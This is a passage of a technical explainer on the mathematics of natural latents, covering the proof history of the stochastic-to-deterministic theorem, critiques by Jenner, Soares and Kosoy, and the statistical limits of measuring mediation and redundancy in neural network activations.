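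The proof starts from $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=D_{KL}(P\,\|\,S)+D_{KL}(S\,\|\,R)$, which holds because $S$ and $R$ both make the latent depend on $X_2$ alone. The last term is at most $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, because $S$ and $R$ are averages of $P$ and $Q$, respectively, with the same weights, and averaging never increases the divergence.

This looks very like the failed theorem, which was a bound on $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$. The difference is in which distribution supplies the data. Under $P$, notes appear only when the bell rings, so the disastrous silent days carry no weight. Under $Q$, where the clerk follows the lamp, they do. The chaining result is therefore true but can't be slotted into the old proof, which needed a latent that actually follows $Q$. (Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a general rule about imposing one pattern of independence after another. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to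 the version for arbitrary patterns.)

### KL or Jensen–Shannon?

On 31 October 2025 Lorell rescued the resampling theorem by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is the number of bits a sample reveals, on average, about a fair coin flip that determined whether it came from $P$ or $Q$. It can't exceed one bit, even if an outcome is possible under $P$ and impossible under $Q$. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument in hops works without a small-error approximation.

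Let $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_{med}$ be the original latent's two redundancy errors and its mediation error, all measured this way. After resampling from $X_1$, the first redundancy error is zero and the other two errors are at most

$$(2\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2\quad\text{and}\quad(2\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{med}})^2.$$

Each new error is therefore at most 5 times the sum of the three old ones. If the old errors are equal, the sharper formulas give a factor of 9, the same as in the failed theorem. For the lamp and the bell, resampling only about doubles the Jensen–Shannon error.

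It isn't obvious that the rest of the theory should switch to Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its cap of one bit makes the theorem true but discards information that the theory needs. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical strings of random bits and the latent is a constant. The constant leaves 20 bits of dependence unexplained for 20-bit strings and a million for million-bit strings, but the Jensen–Shannon mediation error is almost exactly one bit in both cases, so a researcher would learn little from it about how much of a concept is missing. The proofs in the September 2025 paper also constantly split KL divergence into one term for each variable, and Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't split that way. Lorell was unsure whether to change measures, and wanted a better reason than that one proof works.

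The Jensen–Shannon theorem also replaces only the first half of the 2025 proof. The second half, which merges values of the latent, used equations derived for KL errors. So at the end of October 2025, nobody had proved the original conjecture for either KL or Jensen–Shannon errors.

### The search for a bad case

Gillen and Harwood's result left the conjecture open, because there might have been a better way than resampling to build a deterministic latent. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), Harwood and Gillen compared the best deterministic latent with the best stochastic one, scoring each by the sum of its three errors. For two binary observables, the deterministic score was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic score. For observables with three values each, tens of hours of automated search gave ratios of about 1.79, apart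 from a few larger ones when the optimizer got stuck. They almost had a proof for binary observables with even odds, but no good leads on the general case.

They did have an upper bound on the deterministic score. A constant latent has a total error of $I(X_1;X_2)$, one that copies $X_1$ has $H(X_1\mid X_2)$, and one that copies $X_2$ has $H(X_2\mid X_1)$. The best deterministic latent is at least as good as the best of these three, and in many of their tests it was hardly any better. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could have an error much below the best of the three either, but a commenter gave a counterexample. If two strings agree on their first $k$ bits and are independent after that, the shared bits are a natural latent with no error, yet each of the three latents above has an error of $k$ bits.

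The bounty concerned the largest of the three errors, but Harwood and Gillen measured their sum, so their factor of about 2 doesn't settle the bounty's question. Even if the sum at most doubles, the largest error could grow sixfold, because the stochastic latent might have three equal errors and the deterministic latent only one nonzero error. Their finding is therefore compatible with an earlier comment on *$500 Bounty Problem*, which reported examples built from a few random bits where several simple deterministic latents all had a largest error more than five times that of the stochastic latent.

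### The proof of August 2026

The later sources disagree about whether the question is still open because they date from different times. A note added to the online version of the September 2025 paper after Gillen and Harwood's discovery describes the problem as open. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026, also treats the general case as open. The newest note, at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, records that a step in the 2025 proof was invalid and could not be fixed, and links to a new proof from 11 August 2026.

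Lorell produced the new proof by spending about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic function $f$ of the observables satisfies

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid f)+H(f\mid X_1)+H(f\mid X_2)\;\le\; C\,\big[I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\big]$$

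for every latent $\Lambda$. This uses KL errors, so the theory doesn't have to change its measure to get the result.

Lorell's first value for $C$ was 1,771. Others soon lowered it to 698 and then to 96, again with computer-checked proofs, and one of them extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The constant can't be lower than 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

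The theorem's usefulness depends heavily on the size of $C$. A constant latent always has a total error of $I(X_1;X_2)$, so with $C=96$ the theorem guarantees a smaller error only if the stochastic errors total about 1% of the mutual information or less. The best stochastic latent's errors total a few per cent of the mutual information for the coin toss with 1% noise. For Gaussian variables, whose errors have a floor, they total about 14% even at a correlation of 0.999. In both cases the theorem's guarantee is no better than what a constant latent achieves. If $C$ turned out to be 2, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 0.09 bits for the noisy coin, which would be very good.

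The theorem also bounds only the total error. A more useful version, which would bound the redundancy errors without increasing the mediation error, is false, as the same coin shows. Suppose a stochastic latent reveals the first toss 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.945 bits and its total redundancy error is 0.00045 bits. A constant latent is ruled out because its mediation error is slightly larger, at 0.955 bits. Any other deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.045 bits, 100 times that of the stochastic latent, and this factor grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals the toss more rarely. The stronger version fails because a deterministic latent has to pick one of two options that a stochastic latent can mix in any proportion.

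### Which results never depended on the failed proof

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected the stochastic-to-deterministic result to be "foundational for basically all of our work" from then on. They planned to largely abandon stochastic latents and rewrote their paper on that basis within two weeks. The proof later failed, but that doesn't necessarily invalidate the paper.

It didn't, because its theorems assume deterministic redundancy. These are the mediator theorem and its corollaries, and the translation guarantee and its converse. None of their proofs uses resampling.

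In October 2025, Wentworth and Lorell lost the assurance that switching to the deterministic form gave up no generality. The 2026 theorem restores a weak form of that assurance. A researcher who already has a deterministic latent with small errors in her data doesn't need the theorem, because the translation guarantee applies to that latent directly. If she has only a noisy latent, like the full label on the coin, she now knows that a deterministic one exists with at most 96 times the total error. She would still have to find it, and Lorell still hopes for a proof that shows how.

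## What would the variables and the latent be inside a trained network?

Nobody has settled what the variables would be. They could be parts of the network's input, groups of its own units or layers, or the activations of several networks that receive the same input. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal for interpretability uses parts of the input. If the variables are layers or whole networks, an exact natural latent can exist for reasons unrelated to concepts. Even with a good choice of variables, the theorems establish only that some information is present in the activations, not what form it takes.

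### Parts of the input

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the observables are stretches of data and the latent is some of the network's activations. For a language model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be two consecutive passages of a text. Mediation means that someone who knows the activations learns nothing more about the second passage by reading the first. Redundancy means that someone who reads either passage alone could work out the activations.

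The probabilities can come from the training text or from the model's own predictions. The model's predictions are the better choice because the translation guarantee concerns predictions that a person and a network share. With these probabilities, the network's architecture sometimes guarantees mediation. A recurrent network, an older type of language model, processes one token at a time and carries information about earlier tokens only in a fixed-size vector called its state. Its predictions about $X_2$ depend on $X_1$ only through the state at the end of $X_1$, so that state mediates exactly between the two passages. Therefore, any concept that can be determined from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, according to the network's predictions, must be a function of the state.

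A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no such state. While it processes the second passage, it can use its activations for every token in the first. Together those activations mediate exactly, but they include a record of each token, so they amount to a copy of $X_1$. This copy satisfies the half of redundancy that requires $X_1$ to determine the latent, and it fails to be a natural latent only because $X_2$ doesn't determine it. A constant, such as a unit that outputs zero for every input, satisfies both halves of redundancy but fails mediation.

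Wentworth and Lorell expect limited bandwidth to favour the smallest mediator, but the limit may be too loose to have this effect. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A passage of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes at most 8,500 bits, so a single vector could in principle hold seven copies of it. Training might still favour a compact summary for other reasons.

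### An activation can only estimate

Jenner and colleagues report Wentworth's caveat that a latent need not be fully determined by the state of the world. For example, the average energy in one chunk of gas is only an estimate of its temperature. The caveat matters for the biased-die example, in which a researcher looks for activations that encode the bias. An activation is a function of the input, so it can hold at most an estimate of the die's bias.

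The obvious candidate turns out to be a poor one. Suppose the network has seen 200 rolls, each counted as a six or not a six, and every probability of a six was equally likely beforehand. An activation encodes the total number of sixes, which contains everything the rolls reveal about the bias. But for someone who knows the total, many sixes in the first hundred rolls imply few in the second. The mediation error is about 3.4 bits, while the two hundreds share only 2.3 bits to begin with. The total is therefore a worse mediator than a constant. (This calculation is not in Wentworth and Lorell's post.)

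The number of sixes in the first hundred rolls mediates exactly, though knowing the second hundred still leaves about 4.4 bits of uncertainty about that number. So a researcher who wants a mediator should read the activations at the end of the first hundred rolls, though later activations can encode the bias more accurately. Rounding the total number of sixes to a few levels reduces both of its errors.

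### Groups of units and whole layers

A researcher could also treat the network itself as the system under study by running many inputs through it and recording the activations. The network is deterministic, but the inputs vary, so the activations have a joint distribution. $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be two groups of units in one layer. A natural latent is then the information that the layer stores in both groups. Redundancy means that each group alone reveals the latent, and mediation means that, given the latent, neither group carries any information about the other.

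A constant and a copy of one group satisfy the same parts of the definition as before. The input is a new trivial mediator. It determines every activation, so once the input is known, one group gives no further information about another.

With this choice, the translation guarantee applies to two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a theory of the network's activations. Alice might explain them by the objects in a picture, and Bob by a list of learned features. They can use the theorem to determine when their theories translate into each other, which may be useful to two interpretability teams. The theorem doesn't connect either theory to the network's own concepts, because the network isn't trained to predict its own activations.

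When the observables are two whole layers, the definition is almost trivial to satisfy. Let $X_1$ be all the activations in layer 10 and $X_2$ all those in layer 20. The network computes layer 20 from layer 10, so each observable determines $X_2$. $X_2$ also mediates between the two, since conditioning on $X_2$ leaves no uncertainty about it. Layer 20 is therefore an exact natural latent over the pair in any deterministic network, trained or not. Adding layer 30 as a third observable usually rules out an exact natural latent, because the latent would have to contain everything in layer 20 and still be recoverable from layer 30. That is possible only if the network discards no information between layers 20 and 30.

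### Separately trained networks

The third choice looks like the most direct test of whether networks learn the same concepts. A researcher shows the same pictures to two networks and takes the activations of one as $X_1$ and those of the other as $X_2$. The joint distribution comes from the pictures. Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything the two sets of activations have in common, and redundancy means that she could determine the latent from either network's activations alone.

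A constant again satisfies redundancy, and a copy of one network's activations again satisfies mediation. But if both layers retain enough information to reconstruct the picture, the picture itself is an exact natural latent, because each network's activations determine it and it determines them. Wide layers with random weights can also preserve a picture, so two untrained networks could have this same natural latent. To find anything like a concept, the researcher would have to add a restriction that the definition of a natural latent doesn't include, either by using layers that have discarded most of the picture or by limiting the computation allowed for computing the latent from the activations.

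### The 2023 critique

Jenner and colleagues identified the general problem before natural latents existed. At the time, Wentworth's theory defined abstractions in several related ways, such as the information that survives over long distances or the smallest latent that makes a set of variables independent. Jenner and colleagues objected that these definitions ignored how a mind encodes an abstraction and depended on the choice of variables, and that the theorems concerned infinite limits.

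Their example for encoding is a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be. If one network stored a concept plainly and another stored it in this scrambled form, the two would be equivalent in information-theoretic terms, although translating the second into the first would be infeasible.

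They illustrate the choice of variables with two particles that are always either both on the left or both on the right. Either particle's position is enough to determine which side both are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass still determines the side, but the distance doesn't, so the information is no longer redundant.

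The objection about limits mainly targets Wentworth's "telephone theorem", which describes information passing down a chain of variables, as in the children's game. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, whatever information still gets through is perfectly conserved. Jenner and colleagues replied that interesting abstractions lie in the middle of the chain. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy. The layers of a network also form a short chain of this kind.

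They listed further gaps. No theorem showed that minds would be selected to use these abstractions, that the abstractions came in discrete units, or that they were low-dimensional. (They also complained about a lack of major experiments.)

### Does locality fix the variables?

Wentworth agreed with the objections about encoding and infinite limits, and said both had been his main focus in recent months. He disagreed about variables, because he thinks the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. In his view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space, and it doesn't matter how someone describes each patch internally.

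The last point is correct because relabeling the values of $X_1$ without involving $X_2$ doesn't change mutual information or conditional entropy. A physicist who commented on the critique said that research on the branches of quantum wavefunctions has the same problem, and that several groups in that field also use spatial locality to choose their variables.

Jenner was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it seemed perfectly reasonable to him, even though this description mixes the positions of all the particles. He also pointed out that many local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a global one.

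Wentworth's argument is more convincing for inputs, since few people would want to replace two paragraphs of a text with their sum and difference. Jenner's objection is much stronger for the units of a layer, which have no natural positions. In many transformers, an engineer can rotate the coordinates of the main vector that passes from layer to layer and adjust the neighbouring weights so that every output stays the same. Suppose two of those coordinates are jointly Gaussian, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, so that they share 1.20 bits of information. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with multiples of their sum and difference, which share no information, so a natural latent that covered both coordinates disappears.

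A compromise is to group activations by their position in the text or image, which restores a notion of distance. But transformers copy information between positions, so activations for two distant paragraphs may share a fact that only one of the paragraphs contains.

### Soares and the finite number of windows

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had pursued a similar idea, also reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. He tried to apply one of its theorems to an everyday concept, the window, but the theorem needed infinitely many variables and there are only finitely many windows. He looked for a version that behaved well in finite approximations and couldn't find one or get one from Wentworth. Soares objected that the theorem worked at infinity but gave no result for any finite case, whereas physicists often use equations that work in finite cases and ignore complaints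 that they fail at infinity.

Wentworth had a theorem showing that if a short summary of the data captures the information they contain about a latent, the data must mostly follow a simple family of distributions. Soares's other main objection was that the existence of such a summary was what needed explaining. A latent can be small even when no short or easily computed summary of the observations captures the information they contain about it. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap and that he had been confusing small latents with short summaries.

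### What the later theory answered

Natural latents answered most of the objection about infinity, since the new theorems work for as few as two batches of windows. Wentworth told Jenner that this took longer than he had expected.

The dependence on variables remains, but as an explicit assumption that Alice and Bob divide the observables in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it. Two people looking at a gas can easily agree on such a division, but finding one that fits both a person and a layer of a network is most of the difficulty in applying the result to them.

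How a network would encode a natural latent remains an open question. In his 2025 plan, Wentworth acknowledged that we can learn a lot from natural latents about which information a system needs to pass around, but much less about how to represent it. The theory also hasn't produced discrete concepts. If two photographs share both a breed of dog and the weather, their natural latent is the two together, and separating them requires another pair of observables that shares only one. Soares's point about summaries still applies too, since redundancy assumes that functions from each observable to the latent exist, however hard they are to compute.

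### Present, but in what form?

Interpretability researchers usually look for concepts in simple forms, such as directions and sparse features. A concept is represented as a direction if a weighted sum of the activations tracks it. A sparse feature is one of many learned patterns, only a few of which are active for any input. The translation guarantee does not ensure that a latent takes either form, because under it two latents are equivalent whenever each determines the other.

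That allows a great deal of scrambling. Suppose a person can distinguish 1,000 temperatures, and a network assigns each its own code number from 1 to 1,000. There are about $10^{2567}$ ways to do this. The codes steadily rise or fall with temperature in only two of them, but all the assignments are equivalent under the theorem.

A concept can also be spread over several units so that no single unit reveals it. Suppose one unit is a random bit, and a second unit equals the first when a picture contains no dog and differs from it when there is one. Together the two units determine whether there is a dog, but neither alone gives any information about it. If dogs appear in half the pictures, no weighted sum of the two units with a single cutoff is right more than 75% of the time. A researcher who tried only such sums would conclude that the network represents the concept imperfectly, even though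 the two units contain all the information.

Trained networks are probably not this perverse, but their concepts don't always fit a single direction. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, developed a method that splits activations into blocks of several dimensions. In the vision models it examined, it found that most concepts were multidimensional. This is compatible with the theory of natural latents, as a single direction would have been, because the theory makes no prediction about the shape. (Theorems from other fields do constrain the form, under different assumptions.)

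The guarantee can still help researchers search for a concept. If they know the concept must be somewhere in a set of activations, a failed linear probe is a reason to try a more flexible one. But a flexible enough probe could also compute the concept from raw pixels, so its success wouldn't show that the network had computed any part of it.

### Networks that don't need a mediator

The guarantee applies to Bob only if his latent mediates, and training may not require a network to learn a latent that does. An image classifier never has to predict one half of a picture from the other, so it can discard the lighting, the background and the colour of the fur, even though both halves reveal them.

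Suppose the two halves share 100 bits of information, and the last layer keeps only the answer, "cat" or "dog". That answer holds at most one bit, so at least 99 bits of the dependence remain unexplained. Fur colour may be an excellent concept for Alice, recoverable from either half, and still be missing from this layer. The theorem doesn't apply in such a case, so the missing concept doesn't refute it.

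The researcher could make the theorem apply by choosing the picture as $X_1$ and its label as $X_2$. The classifier gives probabilities for the label, and its last layer mediates exactly between the picture and the label it predicts. But each observable must determine the latent, so the latent can't contain more information than the label does. If the picture determines the label, the natural latent is the label, and the theorem guarantees only the concept that people supplied during training.

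Networks that predict missing parts of their data are better candidates, because they need some of the information the parts share. But Soares suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would largely determine which ones the mind used.

### The call for learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at ALTER, reviewed the critique and pointed out a weakness not covered in it. If the claim is that all minds *learn* the same abstractions, the theory has to specify which abstractions they can learn, from how many examples and with how much computation. An earlier comment on Wentworth's work described a possible result that would show that learners can acquire models built from his abstractions using a reasonable number of examples, and that this fails if any essential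 part of his definition is dropped.

Kosoy also distinguished agreement about the world from agreement about the structure of beliefs. She conjectured that certain idealized agents with similar information would come to believe in the same world. This seemed to her too weak for natural abstractions, since the agents could still structure their beliefs differently. Efficient learning might lead them to similar structures, because agents may have to build their beliefs in some economical language to learn at all. She saw the graphical models Wentworth uses as a candidate for that language, though probably not the right one.

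A neural network can fail to learn an exact natural latent. In an extreme example, the data are pairs of strings, each made of 1,000 random bits. A fixed secret list picks out 50 positions, and the number of ones at those positions is either even in both strings or odd in both. This parity is an exact natural latent, since each string determines it and the strings share nothing else. Someone who suspected such a rule could find the list from little more than a thousand pairs by solving linear equations. A neural network trained in the usual way would almost certainly miss it. Such training improves a network gradually, and a partly correct list predicts no better than a wrong one. Missing the rule would increase the network's loss by only one bit per 2,000 bits predicted. The definition of a natural latent doesn't distinguish this parity from temperature, because it doesn't depend on how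 many examples or steps of computation are needed to learn a latent.

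## Can mediation and redundancy be measured in a network?

A researcher can certify that a latent is redundant by predicting it well from each observable. In general, she can't certify that it mediates, because she would have to show that no dependence remains between the observables given the latent, and failing to find any doesn't prove there is none. Language models partly solve this problem by supplying probabilities she would otherwise have to estimate.

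### A test in five steps

Suppose she suspects that one direction in a language model's activations tracks whether a document is about football.

1. She chooses two views. $X_1$ is the first 500 tokens of a document and $X_2$ is the next 500.
2. She chooses a candidate latent. She reads the direction at the end of the first passage and records only whether it is above a cutoff, so $\Lambda$ is a yes-or-no variable.
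3. She measures redundancy. The network computes $\Lambda$ from $X_1$, so that half holds automatically. For the other half, she trains a probe to predict $\Lambda$ from the second passage alone.
4. She measures mediation, which is the number of bits the first passage still provides about the second, given $\Lambda$.
5. She compares the results with baselines. A constant has no redundancy error and a copy of $X_1$ has no mediation error, so her candidate's larger error should be well below the larger error of either. She should also try the same direction in an untrained network, and repeat the measurements on shuffled pairs of passages. Shuffled passages share nothing, so any dependence she finds between them is a measurement error.

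### Redundancy is the easy half

A probe gives a probability $q(\Lambda\mid X_2)$ for each value of the latent. Its average log loss, the cross-entropy, can't be lower than the true uncertainty:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(\Lambda\mid X_2)\big].$$

The difference between the two sides is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A bad probe can therefore make a latent look less redundant than it is, but never more.

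She has to estimate the right-hand side from a finite sample, which is also easy. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives the standard margin of error. If the loss on one example is at most $F$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average over $N$ fresh examples is within $F\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$ of the true cross-entropy. Suppose her probe never gives either answer a probability below one in a thousand, so that $F$ is about 10 bits. At 99% confidence, the margin is 0.05 bits with 100,000 test documents and 0.016 bits with a million. If she tests a million directions on the same million documents and wants 99% confidence in all the results together, the margin rises only to 0.03 bits.

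The guarantee works in one direction only. A probe that does badly doesn't prove that a latent is not redundant, because a better probe might succeed. McAllester and Stratos make the same point about entropy in general. Proving a lower bound on entropy would amount to proving that no model, even a superintelligent one, could predict the data better than the bound allows.

She also has to round the latent first, because a continuous activation has infinitely many digits, and the remaining uncertainty is infinite unless $X_2$ determines all of them.

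Certifying that an activation is redundant is useful even without showing that it mediates. If people already know that a concept mediates, as they do with the bias of the die, the mediator theorem implies that the concept determines any such redundant activation, up to the stated errors.

### Mediation is the hard half

The mediation error is a difference between two uncertainties:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda) = H(X_2\mid\Lambda) - H(X_2\mid X_1,\Lambda).$$

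To show that it is small, she needs an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. A model that predicts the second passage from $\Lambda$ gives the upper bound. The lower bound is difficult because she would have to show that nobody who has read the first passage could predict the second one better.

McAllester and Stratos proved that no method that works for every distribution can establish a large lower bound on entropy. They take a distribution with a vast number of possible outcomes, keep the most common ones, and replace the rest with a smaller set of equally likely ones. For a million samples, tens of trillions of replacements are enough. A sample from either distribution will then almost never contain the same rare outcome twice, so it can't show which distribution it came from. But the altered distribution has an entropy of at most about 47 bits, so a method that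 must be reliable for both can't give a lower bound above that for either. The mediation test is harder still, because the data usually contain each first passage only once and so can't rule out that it determines the second passage completely.

Mutual information has a similar limit. Suppose a method produces a number that is below the true mutual information with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then with $N\ge 50$ samples, that number is at most

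$$2\ln N + 5\ \text{nats}$$

with at least 96% probability. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) For a million samples the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. To certify 100 bits, she would need more than 90 trillion samples.

Real texts probably share more than 47 bits. McAllester and Stratos trained one model to predict a text on its own and another to predict it from a related text, then subtracted the second cross-entropy from the first. This gave about 120 bits for pairs of news articles on related subjects and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. These estimates could be too high or too low, because each cross-entropy is too high by an unknown amount. For shuffled pairs, where the right answer is zero, the method gave about −2.5 bits.

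### Facts hidden in the thirtieth decimal place

The 47-bit limit applies to evidence *against* mediation, meaning proof that some dependence remains. If the latent is continuous, she can't get even that proof without further assumptions. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of whether two variables are independent given a continuous third variable. They proved that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the independence holds, it also detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependence is and however large the sample.

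*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) uses a random number $C$ to illustrate why conditional independence is hard to test. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$ plus separate noise. $A$ and $B$ look strongly related and $C$ looks irrelevant, but $C$ accounts for the whole relationship. Shah and Peters's proof generalises this. Given any data in which two variables remain dependent given the latent, they hide a copy of one variable in the latent's distant digits, which barely changes the numbers but makes the latent a mediator.

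A vector of 4,096 activations can store a fact in tiny differences, so the practical difficulty is the same even though a single 16-bit activation has no thirtieth decimal place. If the latent has only a few values, this difficulty disappears because a researcher can test for independence separately within each value.

| Claim | Can a finite sample certify it without assumptions? |
|---|---|
| The redundancy error is small | Yes, with a good enough probe |
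| The redundancy error is large | No, because a better probe might exist |
| The mediation error is small | No, because dependence might be hidden |
| The mediation error is large, and the latent has a few values | Yes, but no more than about 47 bits from a million samples |
| The mediation error is large, and the latent is continuous | No |

Statisticians test conditional independence anyway, by making assumptions. Shah and Peters propose predicting each observable from the latent and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. For single numbers, such as the brightness of each half of a picture, this works if the predictions improve fast enough with more data. (The product of the two mean squared errors has to shrink faster than $1/n$.)

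He and colleagues studied how such tests fail. In one simulation where the independence held, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them 21% of the time, because the errors in the two predictions were related. Extra test data makes this worse if the predictions don't improve, since the test becomes more sensitive to their errors. Tests can also miss real dependence. If the observables are positively correlated for some values of the latent and negatively for others, the correlations can average to zero, and a simple test won't detect the dependence.

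### When the network is deterministic

Most networks add no randomness, so an activation is an exact function of the input. Mutual information is therefore useless for measuring what a layer has kept. If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information between input and activation is typically infinite. If the inputs come from a finite dataset and no two inputs produce the same activation, it equals the entropy of the dataset, whatever the network has learned.

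This caused a dispute that lasted several years. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and computed the mutual information between each layer and 4,096 equally likely inputs. They found that the mutual information first rose and then fell during training, and interpreted the fall as the network discarding irrelevant detail. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the fall depended on the type of unit and didn't occur in networks with the more common ReLU units.

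Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true quantity couldn't have fallen in networks like the original one. With 4,096 inputs, it stays at 12 bits throughout training, and the binned estimate approaches 12 bits as the bins shrink. The binned estimate fell because activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together, so more of them landed in the same bin. The estimate also depends on how the bins are chosen. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that fixed bins consistently showed less compression than bins adapted to each layer's activity. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating this quantity in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile".

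The same problem is worse for natural latents. Suppose every document in a dataset appears once, and no two share a first or second passage. Either passage then identifies the document, and so does any activation vector that is different for every document. If the researcher treats the dataset as the whole distribution, every such vector satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly, even in a network with random weights. This is why she has to test her probes on documents they weren't trained on.

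Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding Gaussian noise to every unit, but its value then depends on how much noise they add. For a Gaussian unit with a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 3.3 bits of information, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves 6.6. Similarly, when activations are binned, halving the width of narrow bins adds about one bit per unit. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead trains networks whose activations have only a few possible levels, so the mutual information can be computed exactly without being trivial.

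The noise experiments also suggest how to choose a precision for rounding. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of noise to recognise handwritten digits. On average the networks made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. Distinctions much finer than 0.1 hardly matter for this task, so a researcher could reasonably round them away. Choosing the precision this way is better than picking an arbitrary number of bins, though the right precision might differ between directions in the same layer.

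Even with noise, the estimation requires many samples. The error bound of Goldfeld and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. In one of their small examples, the bound required 4 billion samples, although the estimate was already stable at 4 million.

### Using the model's own probabilities

The impossibility results concern methods that must work for every distribution. A researcher can study a language model's own predictive distribution, which she can compute.

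She lets the model write both passages. The model gives the exact probability $P(X_2\mid X_1)$ of each second passage, so she can estimate $H(X_2\mid X_1)$ by simple averaging. This is the term that she couldn't bound from below before. (The latent is a function of $X_1$, so adding it changes nothing.) She then trains a second model, $q$, to predict the second passage from the latent alone:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(X_2\mid X_1)-\log_2 q(X_2\mid\Lambda)\big].$$

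The right-hand side is an upper bound on the mediation error, up to sampling error. This argument is not in McAllester and Stratos's paper, but it is consistent with their theorems, which do not rule out methods that use more information about the distribution.

The bound may be very loose, because it includes the full gap between $q$'s loss and that of the best possible predictor. A gap of 0.05 bits per token adds 25 bits over 500 tokens. To keep the total below 0.1 bits, she would need a gap below 0.0002 bits per token, which is far smaller than the usual gap between two separately trained language models. A second passage of only 20 tokens would reduce the total to one bit, but might not reveal the topic. So she can certify that a latent explains most of a large dependence, but probably not that it explains nearly all of it.

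Image classifiers don't offer this option, because they have no predictive distribution over images.

### What recent estimators can do

A researcher who can't use the model's own probabilities has to estimate the mutual information, with no general guarantee that the estimate is accurate. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that neural estimators are reliable if the dependence runs through a small number of underlying variables. The amount of data needed then depends on that number, not on how many dimensions the observables have. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions, they got reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. They also repeat each estimate on smaller subsets of the data to detect and correct bias, and they report confidence intervals, which most methods lack.

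Their condition is awkward for testing mediation. People who work on natural latents also hope that a few variables explain what the observables share, so the estimator assumes a version of what the researcher is trying to test. Even if the assumption holds for the total dependence, it might fail for the dependence left after conditioning on the latent, which could consist of many weak correlations.

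In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared seven estimators on data where the true mutual information was known, and found that none was best overall. In one test, they paired images of handwritten digits so that the only information the two images shared was which digit they showed, which amounts to 3.3 bits. The three methods that produced an answer from the raw pixels were off by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.0 bits. In a similar test with small colour photographs, they first compressed the images to 16 numbers with a trained network, and four of the seven estimators were then accurate to within about 0.04 bits.

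Compression helps when the compressing network keeps what the images share. In a mediation test, nobody knows what the remaining dependence is, so compression might remove it and make a poor mediator look perfect. On the compressed photographs, one of the seven estimators had an error equal to the true value at every level tested, as if it always returned zero, which would give every latent a perfect score in a mediation test.

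A researcher can guard against this by adding a dependence of known size, such as the same randomly chosen word in both passages, and checking that her method detects the extra bits. If it doesn't, its failure to detect other dependence is weak evidence that none exists.

### Information that a model can use

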